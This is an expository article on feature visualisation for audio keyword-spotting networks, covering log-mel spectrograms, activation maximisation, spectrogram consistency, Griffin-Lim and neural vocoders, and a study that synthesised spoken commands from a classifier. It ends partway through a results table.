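# Feature visualisation for audio models: what it means for a network to "hear" a keyword, and how this differs from image visualisation

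## Keyword spotters, spectrograms and feature visualisation

Feature visualisation is a family of methods for studying what a neural network has learned. A researcher picks one part of the network, such as a single unit or the output for one class, and looks for inputs that make it respond strongly. The inputs can come from a set of real examples, or optimisation can build them from scratch. Researchers developed these methods on networks that classify images, where a person can look at the result.

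Keyword spotters are an obvious place to try feature visualisation on sound. A keyword spotter is a small network that decides whether a short stretch of audio contains one of a few set words. A spotter with a single trigger, such as "Hey Siri", is called a wake-word detector. In *Speech Commands*, Warden (2018) explains that these networks have to be small because they run continuously on the device itself, often on a battery, since sending every sound from every phone to a server would be expensive and bad for privacy. Most of what reaches the microphone is silence, noise or speech meant for someone else, and the detector should not trigger on any of it.

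Small keyword spotters have become much smaller. The first deep keyword spotter, which Chen and colleagues published in 2014, had about 244,000 parameters (adjustable weights), according to *Advances in Small-Footprint Keyword Spotting* (Garai and Samui, 2025). *CircleMatch* (Sun and Gao, September 2026) reports 96.2% accuracy on a standard twelve-class test with 6,694 parameters, and 86.9% with 982.

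### From the sound of "yes" to a decision

A phoneme is the smallest unit of sound that distinguishes one word from another, as the first sound distinguishes "tree" from "three". "Yes" has three phonemes: the glide y, the short vowel e and the hiss s. During the glide and the vowel, the vocal folds produce a buzz, and the throat and mouth act as a resonating tube that strengthens some of its frequencies and weakens others. The strengthened bands are called formants, and their frequencies change as the tongue and jaw move. For the y, the tongue sits high and forward, which puts the lowest formant near 300 Hz and the second above 2,000 Hz. As the mouth opens into the e, the lowest formant rises to 500 or 600 Hz and the second falls. The s has no buzz and consists of noise, most of it above about 4,000 Hz, made by air rushing through a narrow gap behind the teeth.

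The microphone turns all this into a waveform, a series of pressure samples, commonly 16,000 a second for speech. A one-second recording of "yes" is therefore a list of 16,000 numbers, and few spotters take that list as it stands. They convert it first, and the conversion has changed little over the years. *Implementing Keyword Spotting on the MCXN947 Microcontroller with Integrated NPU* (2025) gives a typical version. The program cuts the waveform into frames of 25 milliseconds, or 400 samples, and starts a new frame every 10 milliseconds, so that neighbouring frames overlap and one second yields 98 complete frames. It then fades each frame at both ends by multiplying it with a Hamming window,

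w(n) = 0.54 − 0.46 cos(2πn/N),

because a sound that starts and stops abruptly appears to contain frequencies it does not have.

A Fourier transform then expresses each frame as a sum of pure tones. For every frequency k it gives a complex number X[k], whose size is the strength of the tone and whose angle is its phase, or timing within the frame. The program keeps the power, P[k] = |X[k]|²/N, and discards the phase. The 98 columns of power values, placed side by side, form a spectrogram, a grid showing the sound's energy at each frequency in each frame.

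The full grid is finer than the task needs, so the program pools its frequencies into 40 bands between 40 Hz and 7,600 Hz. The bands follow the mel scale, which spaces frequencies roughly as human hearing does, close together at the bottom and far apart at the top. Under the usual formula, m = 2595 log₁₀(1 + f/700), the centres of the two lowest bands lie about 48 Hz apart and those of the two highest about 450 Hz apart. In "yes", the formants of the y and the e therefore spread over many bands, while the s is covered by few, because only nine of the forty centres lie above 4,000 Hz. López-Espejo, Tan and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Spoken Keyword Spotting*, found that the number of bands in the literature ranges from 20 to 128 and has little effect on accuracy, provided the resolution is not very poor.

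Finally, the program takes the logarithm of each value. Energies in speech range over many orders of magnitude, and without the logarithm a few loud cells would swamp the rest. The logarithm also makes loudness easier to handle, because doubling the sound pressure of a recording adds the same constant to every cell. The 16,000 samples are now a log-mel spectrogram of 40 by 98 cells. A person with some practice can pick out "yes" in it as two or three bright bars drifting in the lower bands, followed by a bright patch at the top. Some spotters, including the microcontroller one, apply a further transform to produce mel-frequency cepstral coefficients, which describe each frame more compactly. According to López-Espejo and colleagues, deep networks do as well or better without this transform.

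The network itself can be simple. A tutorial from TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, trains one on eight words including "yes". It skips the mel bands, shrinks an ordinary spectrogram to 32 by 32 cells and passes it through two convolutional layers. A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, here three cells by three, across its input and computes how well each grid matches the local pattern at every position. The first layer has 32 grids and can pick up simple patterns such as an edge or a short rising bar. The second has 64 and works on combinations of those patterns. Two further layers, in which every unit connects to every value from the layer before, convert the result into one score per word. The layer sizes imply about 1.6 million weights, nearly all of them in one of those last two layers. That is hundreds of times as many weights as in Sun and Gao's largest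 model.

A standard function, the softmax, turns the raw scores z into numbers between 0 and 1 that sum to 1:

pₙ = exp(zₙ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

López-Espejo and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has four classes: "right", "left", other speech, and silence or noise. Given a recording of "left", the network assigns 0.8 to "left" and divides the remaining 0.2 among the other three. The scores always sum to 1, so even a noise unlike anything in training receives some score for every word.

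In use, audio arrives as a continuous stream rather than as separate one-second clips, and the spotter scores one overlapping window after another. Garai and Samui describe the usual method, which averages each word's score over several windows to reduce jitter, compares the average with a threshold, and briefly blocks further detections after each one. The block prevents the same "yes" from being counted twice when two overlapping windows both contain it. If the windows don't overlap, a word that straddles two of them may score too low in each. Thresholds can be strict, such as the 95% used in a twelve-class demonstration for NXP microcontrollers in the company's *MCUXpresso SDK Documentation*.

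The system can then make two kinds of error. A false accept, or false alarm, occurs when it detects a keyword that nobody spoke, and a false reject occurs when it misses one that somebody did speak. *To Wake-up or Not to Wake-up* (Saidutta, Srinivasa and colleagues, 2023) describes reducing false accepts as among the hardest parts of designing a keyword spotter. Raising the threshold reduces false accepts but increases false rejects, and no threshold eliminates both unless the network's scores perfectly separate the keyword from everything else.

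### The Speech Commands dataset

Most of the small keyword spotters in the literature were trained on Speech Commands, a dataset that Warden, then at Google, released in 2017. Version 0.02, from 2018, contains 105,829 utterances of 35 words by 2,618 speakers, including 4,044 utterances of "yes". Volunteers opened a web page on a phone or laptop, saw a random word for a second and a half, and said it aloud in whatever room they were in. Software then kept only the loudest second of each recording, which tends to put the word in the middle of the clip.

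The core vocabulary is twenty common words, made up of the digits zero to nine and ten commands such as "yes", "no", "stop" and "go". Version 0.02 added four more commands. Warden included other words to test whether a model can ignore words that are not keywords, and chose some of these, such as "tree", because they sound like a core word. There are 1,759 recordings of "tree" and 3,727 of "three". However, the most common test does not measure whether a model can tell these two words apart, because its twelve classes are the ten commands, silence, and a single "unknown" class that includes both "tree" and "three" along with all other words.

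For quality control, each clip had one paid listener, who typed the word they heard with the possible words listed in front of them. Warden discarded every clip where the answer did not match the label. So the label "yes" means that the speaker intended to say "yes" and one other person, primed with a list, heard it. This is a reasonable standard for training, but it removes the borderline recordings on which a network and a listener might disagree.

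Warden's baseline network, now outdated, classified 88.2% of the test clips correctly. On a continuous ten-minute stream, the same model detected only 49% of the words, 46% with the correct label and 3% with a wrong one. Accuracy on clips that each contain one centred word is a poor guide to how well a keyword spotter will work in everyday use.

### Activation maximisation

The central technique of feature visualisation dates from June 2009, when Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, asked what the units deep inside a network respond to. One could look through the training data for the examples that excite a unit most. But this leaves the researcher to guess what the examples have in common, and the group saw no reason to stay within the dataset. They treated the input itself as the thing to adjust. With the network's weights fixed,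 they looked for the input x that maximises the unit's activation, among all inputs of a given overall size ρ:

x* = argmax h(x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ.

Without some such limit the search could often raise the activation just by making the input larger.

They began with random pixels, computed the gradient (for each pixel, how much a small increase would raise the activation), moved every pixel a little in that direction, rescaled the image to the average size of the training images, and repeated until the activation stopped rising. Training a network uses gradients in a similar way, but adjusts the weights instead of the input. They tried the method on handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels and on 12 by 12 patches of natural images. To their surprise, nine different random starts mostly led to the same pattern. The patterns for units in the third layer of the digit networks looked like parts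 of digits or pseudo-digits. On patches of 20 by 20 pixels, different starts no longer led to the same pattern, and they suspected that the method had worked earlier because their data were simple.

Their paper also states an assumption that feature visualisation for audio depends on, which is that the inputs can be displayed in a form that means something to people. It lists waveforms alongside images as inputs that are convenient to visualise, but all its experiments use images.

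Later work puts the limit on x into a separate term. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, write the problem as

x* = argmax over x of [a(x) − R(x)],

where a(x) is the activation of interest and R(x), the regulariser, is a penalty that grows as x becomes less natural. Each step of the search is then

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + ε₁ ∂a/∂x − ε₂ ∂R/∂x,

with the two small numbers ε₁ and ε₂ setting how far to follow each gradient.

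Image researchers added R because without it the results were usually unrecognisable. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, maximising an image classifier's "bell pepper" output produced an image that the classifier labelled a bell pepper but that looks like coloured static to a person. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, attribute the static to the gradient, which often has large components at high spatial frequencies, where natural images have little energy. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) introduced several regularisers at once for this reason. The options now include penalties on extreme pixel values or on differences between neighbouring pixels, a slight blur at every step, and small random shifts of the image during the search. A stronger option is to search only among images that a second, generative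 network can produce.

All of these are priors, constraints that keep the synthesised input close to natural ones. If a(x) is the logarithm of the probability of the class given the image, and −R(x) is the logarithm of the probability of the image itself, then the search maximises the joint probability of the class and the image. The resulting picture therefore reflects both the network and the prior, and a bell pepper may look beautiful mostly because of R.

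The choice of a(x) matters as well. A softmax probability can rise merely because the other classes' scores fall, so Zhu and Cangelosi maximise the raw score z instead. Nguyen and colleagues see a case for the softmax for finding what distinguishes a class, because an image that maximises the raw score for "hartebeest" tends to raise the score for "impala" too. Similarly, an input that maximises the raw score for "no" could well raise the score for "go".

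In principle, the same formula can be applied to a keyword spotter. The input x is a spectrogram or a waveform, a(x) is the score for "yes", and gradient ascent adjusts x to raise that score. The regulariser R is harder to carry over. Blurring suits photographs because fine noise in them is nearly always an artefact, but the "s" in "yes" is itself noise, so a smoothness penalty on the waveform would penalise one of the word's three phonemes.

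### What "the network hears the keyword" can mean

The demonstration program in Espressif's *micro speech*, written for the company's microcontrollers, prints "Heard yes" with a score and a time when it detects the word "yes". Literally, this message means that the score was high enough. People who say a network hears a word usually mean more than this, and they can mean at least three separate things.

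One is a claim about which sounds the network accepts. If s(x) is the final "yes" score of a sound x and τ is the threshold, the accepted set is every x with s(x) ≥ τ, whether or not it contains the keyword. Ordinary test errors reveal a small part of such sets. In *Sub-mW Keyword Spotting on an MCU* (2022), the mistakes cluster in pairs such as "no" and "go". *Improving Pretrained YAMNet for Enhanced Speech Command Detection via Transfer Learning* (2025) reports that "go" and "on" are mistaken most often for "no" and "off", while "yes" is classified correctly 96.17% of the time. But such tests cover only a few dozen words. Finding out how far an accepted set extends requires testing the detector on many other sounds, including near-miss words and synthetic inputs that nobody would think to record. An input made by activation maximisation belongs to the set if it reaches the threshold, but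 it may not be typical of the set.

Another claim concerns which parts of the sound the decision depends on. Suppose a spotter scored "yes" only by a hiss near the end of the clip. Of the ten standard commands, only "yes" ends in s, so the shortcut would work very well on those ten, and the spotter would accept nearly every real "yes". Words in the unknown class that also end in an s sound, such as "house" and "six", might expose the shortcut. One could not detect it from the recordings that most excite the "yes" output, because they all contain the vowel as well as the hiss. Nguyen and colleagues describe the same difficulty with a unit that responds to a photograph of a bird on a branch, since one cannot tell from the photograph alone whether the bird or the branch matters. The evidence has to come from within individual utterances, so one can silence the s in a real "yes" and see whether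 the score falls, or use an attribution method, which scores how much each part of a particular input contributed to the output.

The remaining claim is about invariance, meaning which changes leave the network's response the same and whether people disregard the same changes. A unit's best input cannot show this because it is a single point. *Visualization of optimal stimuli and invariances* argues for also showing the directions in which that input can be altered with little effect on the unit's response. Sun and Gao offer a small example in sound. Their network compares each frame of a recording with five learned reference patterns for every word. They shifted one recording of "yes" 200 milliseconds earlier and later, and separately squeezed it to 80% of its length. The peaks in the five response curves moved with the shifts, drew closer together under the squeeze, and largely kept their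 order.

A person would presumably still hear "yes" each time, but the experiment had no listeners to confirm this. It also followed only one recording through the network's internal responses, and did not report whether the final score held steady. Part of the result was also built into the network, whose timing statistics stay the same when all the curves shift together around the circle onto which it maps time. To show that a network and a person share an invariance, researchers would have to play the same altered sounds to both. These should include changes that people don't notice but that might affect the network's response, and changes that don't affect the network's response but might sound grotesque to people.

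## How spectrograms differ from images and from waveforms

A convolutional layer processes a log-mel spectrogram exactly as it would a small greyscale picture, so image researchers' programs for activation maximisation will run on spectrograms without modification. But the priors in those programs may not suit spectrograms, because each encodes a fact about photographs. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article on the image methods, lists smoothness penalties, blurring and small random shifts, along with random rotation and scaling, which allow only patterns that survive these changes to build up.

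Researchers have applied these priors to sound. *Enhancing the analysis of murine neonatal ultrasonic vocalizations* (2024) describes activation maximisation on a classifier of mouse calls, using random transformations of the spectrogram like those used on images.

### Time and frequency as axes

A cat in a photograph is still a cat if it moves horizontally or vertically. *Spectrogram features for audio and speech analysis* (McLoughlin, Pham and colleagues, 2026) points out that in a spectrogram, only a horizontal move is sure to preserve the sound. A shift along the time axis makes the same sound come earlier or later, but a large shift along the frequency axis can turn it into a different sound.

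A random shift of four pixels would be harmless in a photograph a few hundred pixels wide, but a vertical shift of four bands can change the speech sound in a spectrogram with the usual 40 mel bands. Moving the spectrogram up by one band raises a formant at 300 Hz by about 61 Hz, or 20%, and a formant at 2,000 Hz by 164 Hz, or 8%. Moving it up by four bands raises the lowest formant of the y in "yes" from 300 Hz to 566 Hz, where the lowest formant of the e belongs. It also raises the second formant from 2,000 Hz to about 2,700 Hz, whereas a speaker going from y to e lowers it, so the result matches neither that speaker's y nor their e.

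Small vertical shifts are easier to justify. A shorter vocal tract raises all the formants by roughly the same percentage, and people recognise words whatever its length, as Romero, Tomczak and colleagues (2020) note in *Wavelet Networks*. On a logarithmic frequency axis a fixed percentage is a fixed distance, so a small shift there imitates a change of speaker. The mel axis is only partly logarithmic, which is why a shift of one band changed the frequency by 20% in one place and 8% in another.

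On a linear frequency axis, even a small upward shift turns the spectrogram of a voice into a pattern that a voice does not produce. A voice with a pitch of 120 Hz has energy at its harmonics, which are the multiples 120, 240, 360 Hz and so on. In a spectrogram whose rows are 31.25 Hz apart, moving everything up by two rows puts the first three harmonics at 182.5, 302.5 and 422.5 Hz. They are still 120 Hz apart but are no longer multiples of 120 Hz. When a real voice rises in pitch, its harmonics also move further apart, as Huzaifah and Wyse (2019) explain in *Applying Visual Domain Style Transfer and Texture Synthesis Techniques to Audio*.

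Scaling goes wrong in a different way. Enlarging an object in a photograph makes it look closer. The nearest equivalent in sound is a change of playback speed, and Romero and colleagues give its effect on a spectrogram. If a recording plays s times slower, its new power at time u and frequency ξ is

|S′(u, ξ)|² ≈ s² |S(u/s, sξ)|²,

where S is the transform of the original and the approximation needs long windows. The slower recording lasts s times as long, and all its frequencies are s times lower. So a change of speed stretches one axis and squeezes the other, while image scaling stretches both. Image programs also usually scale about the centre of the picture. Enlarging a linear spectrogram that runs from 0 to 8,000 Hz by 10% in this way sends each frequency f to 1.1f − 400 Hz. A formant at 550 Hz ends up at 205 Hz, and one at 300 Hz drops off the bottom.

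Rotating a spectrogram has no counterpart in sound, because it mixes time with frequency. Rotating a spectrogram of 40 frequency bands and 98 time frames by five degrees makes a level tone climb between eight and nine bands in one second, so a tone that starts at 300 Hz ends near 950 Hz. Biologists commonly sort mouse calls by the shape of their pitch contour, and a rotation could turn a flat call into a rising one. Mirroring the time axis also changes the sound, since a reversed "yes" begins with the hiss of the "s". Of the random transformations used in image visualisation, only a shift in time carries over intact. A keyword spotter already has to tolerate such shifts, because the word can fall anywhere in the window.

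### Harmonics and overlapping sounds

An object in a photograph usually occupies a connected patch of pixels, whereas a vowel in a finely resolved spectrogram is a stack of thin horizontal lines, one for each harmonic, with dark gaps between them. At a pitch of 120 Hz, there are 33 such lines below 4,000 Hz. If the spectrogram's rows are 31.25 Hz apart, a filter three rows high covers at most one line at a time.

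This matters for smoothness penalties. The commonest one, total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring cells:

R(x) = Σ |x[m, n] − x[m+1, n]| + Σ |x[m, n] − x[m, n+1]|,

where m counts frequencies and n counts frames. On a photograph, most of the total comes from the outlines of objects. On a vowel, every harmonic contributes to the first sum twice in each frame, at its lower edge and at its upper edge. The search can reduce the penalty by filling in the dark gaps, which makes a voiced vowel more like a whisper. With 40 mel bands the damage is smaller, because the bands above about 1,300 Hz are more than 120 Hz apart and blend the harmonics of this voice in any case. The second sum penalises anything sudden, such as the burst of the t in "two", which may fill only a column or two.

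One can design a smoothness penalty for sound instead. *Audio Inpainting in Time-Frequency Domain with Phase-Aware Prior* (Balušík and Rajmic, 2026) uses one to fill in missing columns of a spectrogram. The penalty compares neighbours along the time axis only, and it works on complex numbers, which include the phase. A steady tone advances its phase by a predictable amount from each frame to the next. The method estimates the frequency in each cell, undoes the phase advance that this frequency implies, and penalises the change that remains, so a steady tone and its harmonics incur no penalty. It beat a neural network, an autoregressive method and a simpler sparsity method in perceived quality at every gap length tested.

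However, their penalty has two drawbacks for visualising keywords. It discourages noise, so it would suppress the s of "yes". It also requires phase, which a typical keyword spotter's input doesn't include.

Overlap is another difference. Objects in a photograph hide one another, so a pixel nearly always belongs to a single object. Sounds add. If two sounds have the complex values A and B in the same cell, the power of the mixture there is

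|A + B|² = |A|² + |B|² + 2|A||B| cos θ,

where θ is the difference between their phases. Averaged over all phases, the powers simply add. In any one cell, two equally strong sounds can produce anything from silence to four times the power of either. Huzaifah and Wyse note that human hearing routinely assigns the energy of one cell to more than one source. A prior that favours solid surfaces with clear edges would steer the search away from a word with a hum underneath it, although microphones record such mixtures constantly. And a person who looks at a synthesised spectrogram can't assume that each bright region belongs to one pattern.

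When Huzaifah and Wyse transferred the texture of one sound to another, clipping every spectrogram cell to the range from 0 to 1 left many cells stuck at 0 or 1 and made the results sound worse. The same clipping works reasonably well for images. They replaced it with a penalty that grows as a value moves outside the range.

Some image priors come from a network's structure. An untrained convolutional network fits a natural image more readily than noise, and image researchers use this tendency to clean up photographs. *Deep Audio Priors Emerge From Harmonic Convolutional Networks* tested for the same tendency in audio networks and found no strong evidence of it. When the networks were fitted to steady tones of 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 Hz with added noise, they fitted the noise as quickly as the tones. The paper's remedy, harmonic convolution, builds the harmonic structure of sound into the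 filters.

Training on photographs doesn't give a network a good prior for audio. In *Audio spectrogram representations for processing with Convolutional Neural Networks*, Wyse (2017) copied a spectrogram into the three colour channels of an image-trained network to transfer texture, and heard artefacts in the results. A small network trained on 2,000 recordings of everyday sounds did not produce them.

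Convolutional networks recognise words in spectrograms very well despite these differences. Training can adjust a network's weights to patterns whose meaning differs between the lower and upper frequency bands, and the fully connected layers of a small keyword spotter retain each pattern's position. A regulariser copied from image work gets no such adjustment, so the differences are a much bigger problem for synthesising inputs than for classifying them.

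### Counting magnitudes and samples

Any grid of pixel values is a picture, even if it looks like static, but a grid of spectrogram values may not be the spectrogram of any sound. A simple counting argument explains why.

One second of sound has 16,000 samples, which the usual framing divides into 98 overlapping frames of 400. A common choice is to pad each frame with zeros to 512 samples before the Fourier transform, which gives 257 frequencies from 0 to 8,000 Hz. The spectrogram therefore has 257 × 98 = 25,186 magnitudes, over 9,000 more than there are samples. The spectrograms of all possible waveforms form a surface of at most 16,000 dimensions inside a space of 25,186 dimensions. A grid of magnitudes picked at random from that space has zero probability of lying on the surface, so nearly all grids do not correspond to any sound.

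The extra numbers exist because the frames overlap. Each frame shares 240 of its 400 samples with the next one, so every sample in a frame also lies in the frame before it or the frame after it. If both of those frames are completely silent, the frame between them must be silent too, so no sound can produce one bright column between two black ones. Energy also spreads along the frequency axis. A 25-millisecond piece of a pure tone covers about five rows, because the Hamming window spreads its energy over about 160 Hz. Unregularised gradient ascent tends to produce details like a lone bright cell surrounded by dark ones, which cannot occur in the spectrogram of any sound.

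Signal researchers call a spectrogram consistent if it is the transform of some waveform. Let G be the transform from waveform to complex spectrogram, and G† the inverse transform, which turns any complex grid into a waveform. A grid X is consistent if

G(G†(X)) = X,

that is, if converting it to sound and back leaves it unchanged. In *Explicit consistency constraints for STFT spectrograms and their application to phase reconstruction*, Le Roux, Ono and Sagayama (2008) derived the conditions that the complex numbers in a grid must satisfy, and turned them into a measure of how far a grid is from being consistent. Many inconsistent grids convert to the same waveform as X does, as Balušík and Rajmic note, but only one consistent grid does.

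Even simple edits can break a spectrogram's consistency. Balušík and Rajmic silenced 2,048 samples of a recording and computed its spectrogram from frames of the same length that overlapped by 75%. Seven columns changed, but only one became empty. When they blanked four whole columns of the spectrogram and converted the result to sound, the recording faded out and back in, with no clean silence between. A researcher who blanks part of a spectrogram to see whether the "yes" score falls is therefore usually giving the network a spectrogram that no recording could produce.

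Activation maximisation on the full grid adjusts all 25,186 cells as though they were independent. Almost any step of gradient ascent therefore gives an inconsistent spectrogram, one that no waveform could produce, and the usual image priors do not restore consistency.

A mel spectrogram, by contrast, contains fewer numbers than the waveform. Forty bands and 98 frames make 3,920 numbers, about a quarter of the 16,000 samples. A typical waveform can therefore be changed slightly in at least 16,000 − 3,920 = 12,080 independent ways that, to a first approximation, leave its mel spectrogram the same. Very many waveforms share one mel spectrogram, and a spotter that takes this input must give them all the same score. Training did not produce this invariance, and listeners need not share it. Some synthesised mel spectrograms still match no waveform, such as one with a loud column between two silent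 ones.

The information is lost in two stages, and the first, discarding the phase, can in principle be reversed almost completely. Hasegawa-Johnson (2005), in a mailing-list message on reconstructing speech from magnitudes, summarises a 1983 result that the magnitudes alone are enough to reconstruct the signal if neighbouring frames overlap by at least half a window. The usual frames overlap by 60%, so the full grid of 25,186 magnitudes in principle determines the waveform, except that an inverted waveform has the same magnitudes. The phase is implicit in the relations between overlapping frames. Pooling into mel bands then removes most of the magnitudes those relations depend on. It leaves 40 equations for the 257 unknown magnitudes in each column, and infinitely many solutions fit.

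*Signal Reconstruction from Mel-Spectrogram Based on Bi-Level Consistency of Full-Band Magnitude* (Masuyama, Ueno and Ono, 2023) measured how much speech quality is lost by pooling frequencies into mel bands. Recorded speech was converted to mel spectrograms and back, then scored with PESQ, an automatic estimate of how listeners would rate speech quality, with a maximum of about 4.5. The standard method, which estimates the full magnitudes one frame at a time and then the phases, scored 3.82 with 160 bands and 3.31 with 80. The paper's own method, which estimates magnitudes and phases together so that neighbouring frames agree, scored 4.06 and 3.68. Many keyword spotters use only 40 bands, which would probably reduce the quality further.

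### The Griffin-Lim algorithm

To play a synthesised spectrogram to a person, a researcher must find phases for it. Bad phases are audible. For example, phases that don't fit the magnitudes can make the loudness fluctuate, an effect called amplitude modulation (Sun and Smith, 2012, *Convex Signal Estimation from a Magnitude Spectrogram*). The classic way to find better phases is Griffin and Lim's 1984 algorithm, which starts from a grid A of target magnitudes and proceeds as follows.

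1. Give every cell of A a phase, usually a random one.
2. Convert the grid to a waveform. Each frame produces its own version of the samples it covers, and where overlapping frames disagree, the inverse transform takes a weighted average.
3. Compute the complex spectrogram of that waveform. It is consistent, because it came from a waveform, but the averaging has changed its magnitudes.
4. Keep the new phases, put the magnitudes of A back, and return to step 2.

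In symbols, each round computes

Xₖ₊₁ = P_C(P_A(Xₖ)), with P_A(X) = A · X/|X| and P_C(X) = G(G†(X)).

P_A moves the grid to the nearest grid with the target magnitudes, and P_C moves it to the nearest consistent grid. Griffin and Lim showed that the error between the estimated sound's magnitudes and the target magnitudes falls with each round.

A steady tone of 1,050 Hz shows how the algorithm finds phases. The tone completes ten and a half cycles in the 10 milliseconds between frames, so its phase, measured from the start of each frame, must shift by half a cycle from one frame to the next. With random phases, two neighbouring frames will generally be out of step, and their tones partly cancel in the 240 samples they share. Averaging leaves a tone with a phase somewhere between the two. When the algorithm transforms the averaged waveform again, both frames take their new phases partly from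 this shared stretch, so their tones cancel less in the next round. *From Spikes to Speech* (2025) says the method succeeds because of this overlap and the leakage of energy into nearby frequencies, since both make neighbouring cells carry information about each other.

Even on spectrograms of real speech, the algorithm can settle into a local minimum, because the set of grids with magnitudes A is not convex (each cell can lie anywhere on a circle). Wyse names this as an obstacle to good reconstruction. The algorithm also relies on consistency alone and includes no knowledge of speech. *Deep Griffin-Lim Iteration* (Masuyama, Yatabe and colleagues, 2019) gives this as the reason why the algorithm often needs many rounds and still produces poor sound.

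Artificial spectrograms add a more basic problem, because if A came from gradient ascent, there may be no consistent grid with those magnitudes. In that case, the algorithm can only approach a waveform whose magnitudes are close to A. Oyamada, Kameoka and colleagues (2018), in *Generative Adversarial Network-Based Approach to Signal Reconstruction from Magnitude Spectrograms*, cite artificially created spectrograms as a case where the algorithm does not produce high-quality audio, however many rounds it runs.

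The optimiser finds a spectrogram that excites the "yes" output, but the sound made from it has a different spectrogram. For feature visualisation, this is a worse problem than the poor sound quality. If the excitation depended on fine details lost in the conversion to sound, the network might not respond to the sound at all. One can check this by running the spotter on the finished sound's spectrogram. The mismatch does not arise if the optimiser adjusts the waveform directly, through a front end that passes gradients back to the samples.

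### What a neural vocoder adds

Griffin-Lim is one kind of vocoder, a program that turns a spectrogram back into a waveform. Most recent speech systems use a neural network as the vocoder. Developers train it on pairs of recordings and spectrograms, often mel spectrograms, until it can produce a plausible recording from the spectrogram alone. An enormous number of waveforms fit the same mel spectrogram, and the network learns to produce one that resembles its training data.

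A trained network can supply information that the spectrogram lacks. Oyamada and colleagues trained a network on 28 speakers to improve on the result of five rounds of Griffin-Lim. In 50 comparisons using speech from two other speakers, five listeners preferred the network's output to that of 400 rounds of Griffin-Lim 76% of the time. The test was small, and the spectrograms came from real speech. According to *SoundPlot* (2026), a framework for analysing birdsong, neural vocoders generally sound better but need a lot of training data and computation, and Griffin-Lim remains common where researchers want fast and repeatable output.

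Neural vocoders are less reliable on input unlike their training data, and a spectrogram made by activation maximisation is very unlike it. *GLA-Grad++* (Baoueb, Bie and colleagues, 2025) studied WaveGrad, a vocoder that starts from random noise and removes it in steps, guided by a mel spectrogram. Such vocoders perform worse when the spectrogram or the speaker differs from the training data. On ten speakers absent from that data, WaveGrad with six steps scored 0.907 on an automatic measure of intelligibility with a maximum of 1, while Griffin-Lim scored 0.971 from the same 128-band mel spectrograms. Griffin-Lim also scored higher on PESQ, a measure of speech quality, at 3.82 against 3.45. These results cover only a fast setting of one vocoder, but they show that a neural vocoder does not always produce clearer speech than Griffin-Lim.

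Baoueb and colleagues also mention that Griffin-Lim changes only the phases and is designed to keep the magnitudes it receives, while the diffusion vocoder changes the magnitudes as well. This difference matters more for feature visualisation than either score. If someone synthesises a spectrogram for "yes" and converts it to audio with such a vocoder, the vocoder may remove parts that the search produced and add others that it didn't.

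If listeners hear "yes" in the reconstructed audio, the spectrogram may contain the word, or it may contain only a few vague bars in roughly the right places, which a vocoder trained only on speech has turned into a syllable. Even the pitch of the voice may come largely from the vocoder, since 40 mel bands separate the harmonics of a low voice only at the bottom of the frequency range. If listeners hear only buzzing, the spectrogram may not resemble speech, or it may contain a recognisable word that the phase reconstruction ruined. Success through Griffin-Lim is therefore stronger evidence about the network than success through a neural vocoder, because Griffin-Lim isn't trained on speech, but failure through Griffin-Lim is weaker evidence.

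A listener who hears a synthesised spectrogram through a vocoder judges the network and the vocoder together. The listening scores in *Towards Debugging Deep Neural Networks by Generating Speech Utterances* (2019), for example, are for spectrograms played through WaveNet, a neural vocoder. Running two other spectrograms through the same vocoder can help separate the two contributions. The spectrogram of a real "yes" shows how clear the word could have been at best, and a spectrogram optimised for no word shows how much speech the vocoder adds by itself.

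Someone studying a spectrogram-based keyword spotter can look at the spectrogram if they have learned to read one, but they need a vocoder to hear it, and every vocoder adds something of its own to the sound. In image visualisation, a generative network used as a prior also affects the picture, but a researcher can leave the prior out and look at the exact pixels the network received.

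## Synthesising spoken commands from a classifier's spectrogram input

*Towards Debugging Deep Neural Networks by Generating Speech Utterances* (2019), by Bilal Soomro and three colleagues, is the most direct attempt to synthesise spoken commands from a word classifier. They ran activation maximisation on a network trained on Speech Commands, converted the resulting spectrograms to sound, and asked people to rate it. They hoped to learn what such a network "listens to" and why it misclassifies some recordings.

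### The classifier, the decoder and the search

The classifier was an ordinary convolutional network that took a mel spectrogram and chose one of the dataset's 35 words. It classified 82.75% of the test recordings correctly. This was unremarkable even then, since the winner of a public competition on the first version of the dataset, which had fewer classes, had reached 91%.

To produce sound, the group used a WaveNet vocoder that others had already trained on recordings of one woman reading aloud. They computed the classifier's spectrograms with the vocoder's own code, so anything the search produced was already in the format the vocoder required.

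They ran the search in two ways. The simpler one is plain gradient ascent on the cells of the spectrogram, with no regulariser. The second version adds a prior. The group trained an autoencoder on Speech Commands, that is, an encoder that squeezes a spectrogram into a short list of numbers, called a code, and a decoder that rebuilds the spectrogram from the code. They then kept the decoder G, connected its output to the classifier's input, and adjusted the code z instead of the cells:

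zₙ₊₁ = zₙ + α ∂h(G(z))/∂z,

where h is the score of the target word and α is the step size. The idea came from image research. Nguyen and colleagues describe a version that searches among codes of 4,096 numbers, which an image generator turns into pictures.

A little algebra shows what difference the decoder makes. Let g be the gradient of the score with respect to the cells, and let J be the matrix that records how much each cell changes when each number in the code changes. A small step without the decoder changes the spectrogram by αg. A small step in the code changes it by about

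Δx = α J Jᵀ g.

If brightening one isolated cell would greatly raise the score for "left", the direct search brightens that cell. The search through the decoder can brighten it only along with the other cells the decoder changes at the same time. A decoder trained on speech probably changes cells in groups, such as a stretch of a formant.

Some searches started from random noise, or from a random code when the decoder was used. Others started from real test recordings and altered them to strengthen the classifier's response to the word spoken. The group also trained a second classifier to the same specification to test whether the finished spectrograms would work on a network that the search had not targeted.

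### Results with and without the decoder

Starting from noise, the group ran 10,000 searches per word with each method.

| Measure | Without decoder | With decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Started from noise: first classifier gives the target word | 96.8% | 92.1% |
| Started from noise: second classifier gives the target word | 7.6% | 67.5% |
| Started from noise: words with an average clarity rating above 1.5 out of 5 | 1 of 35 | 23 of 35 |
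| Started from a real recording: average clarity rating | 3.58 | 2.97 |

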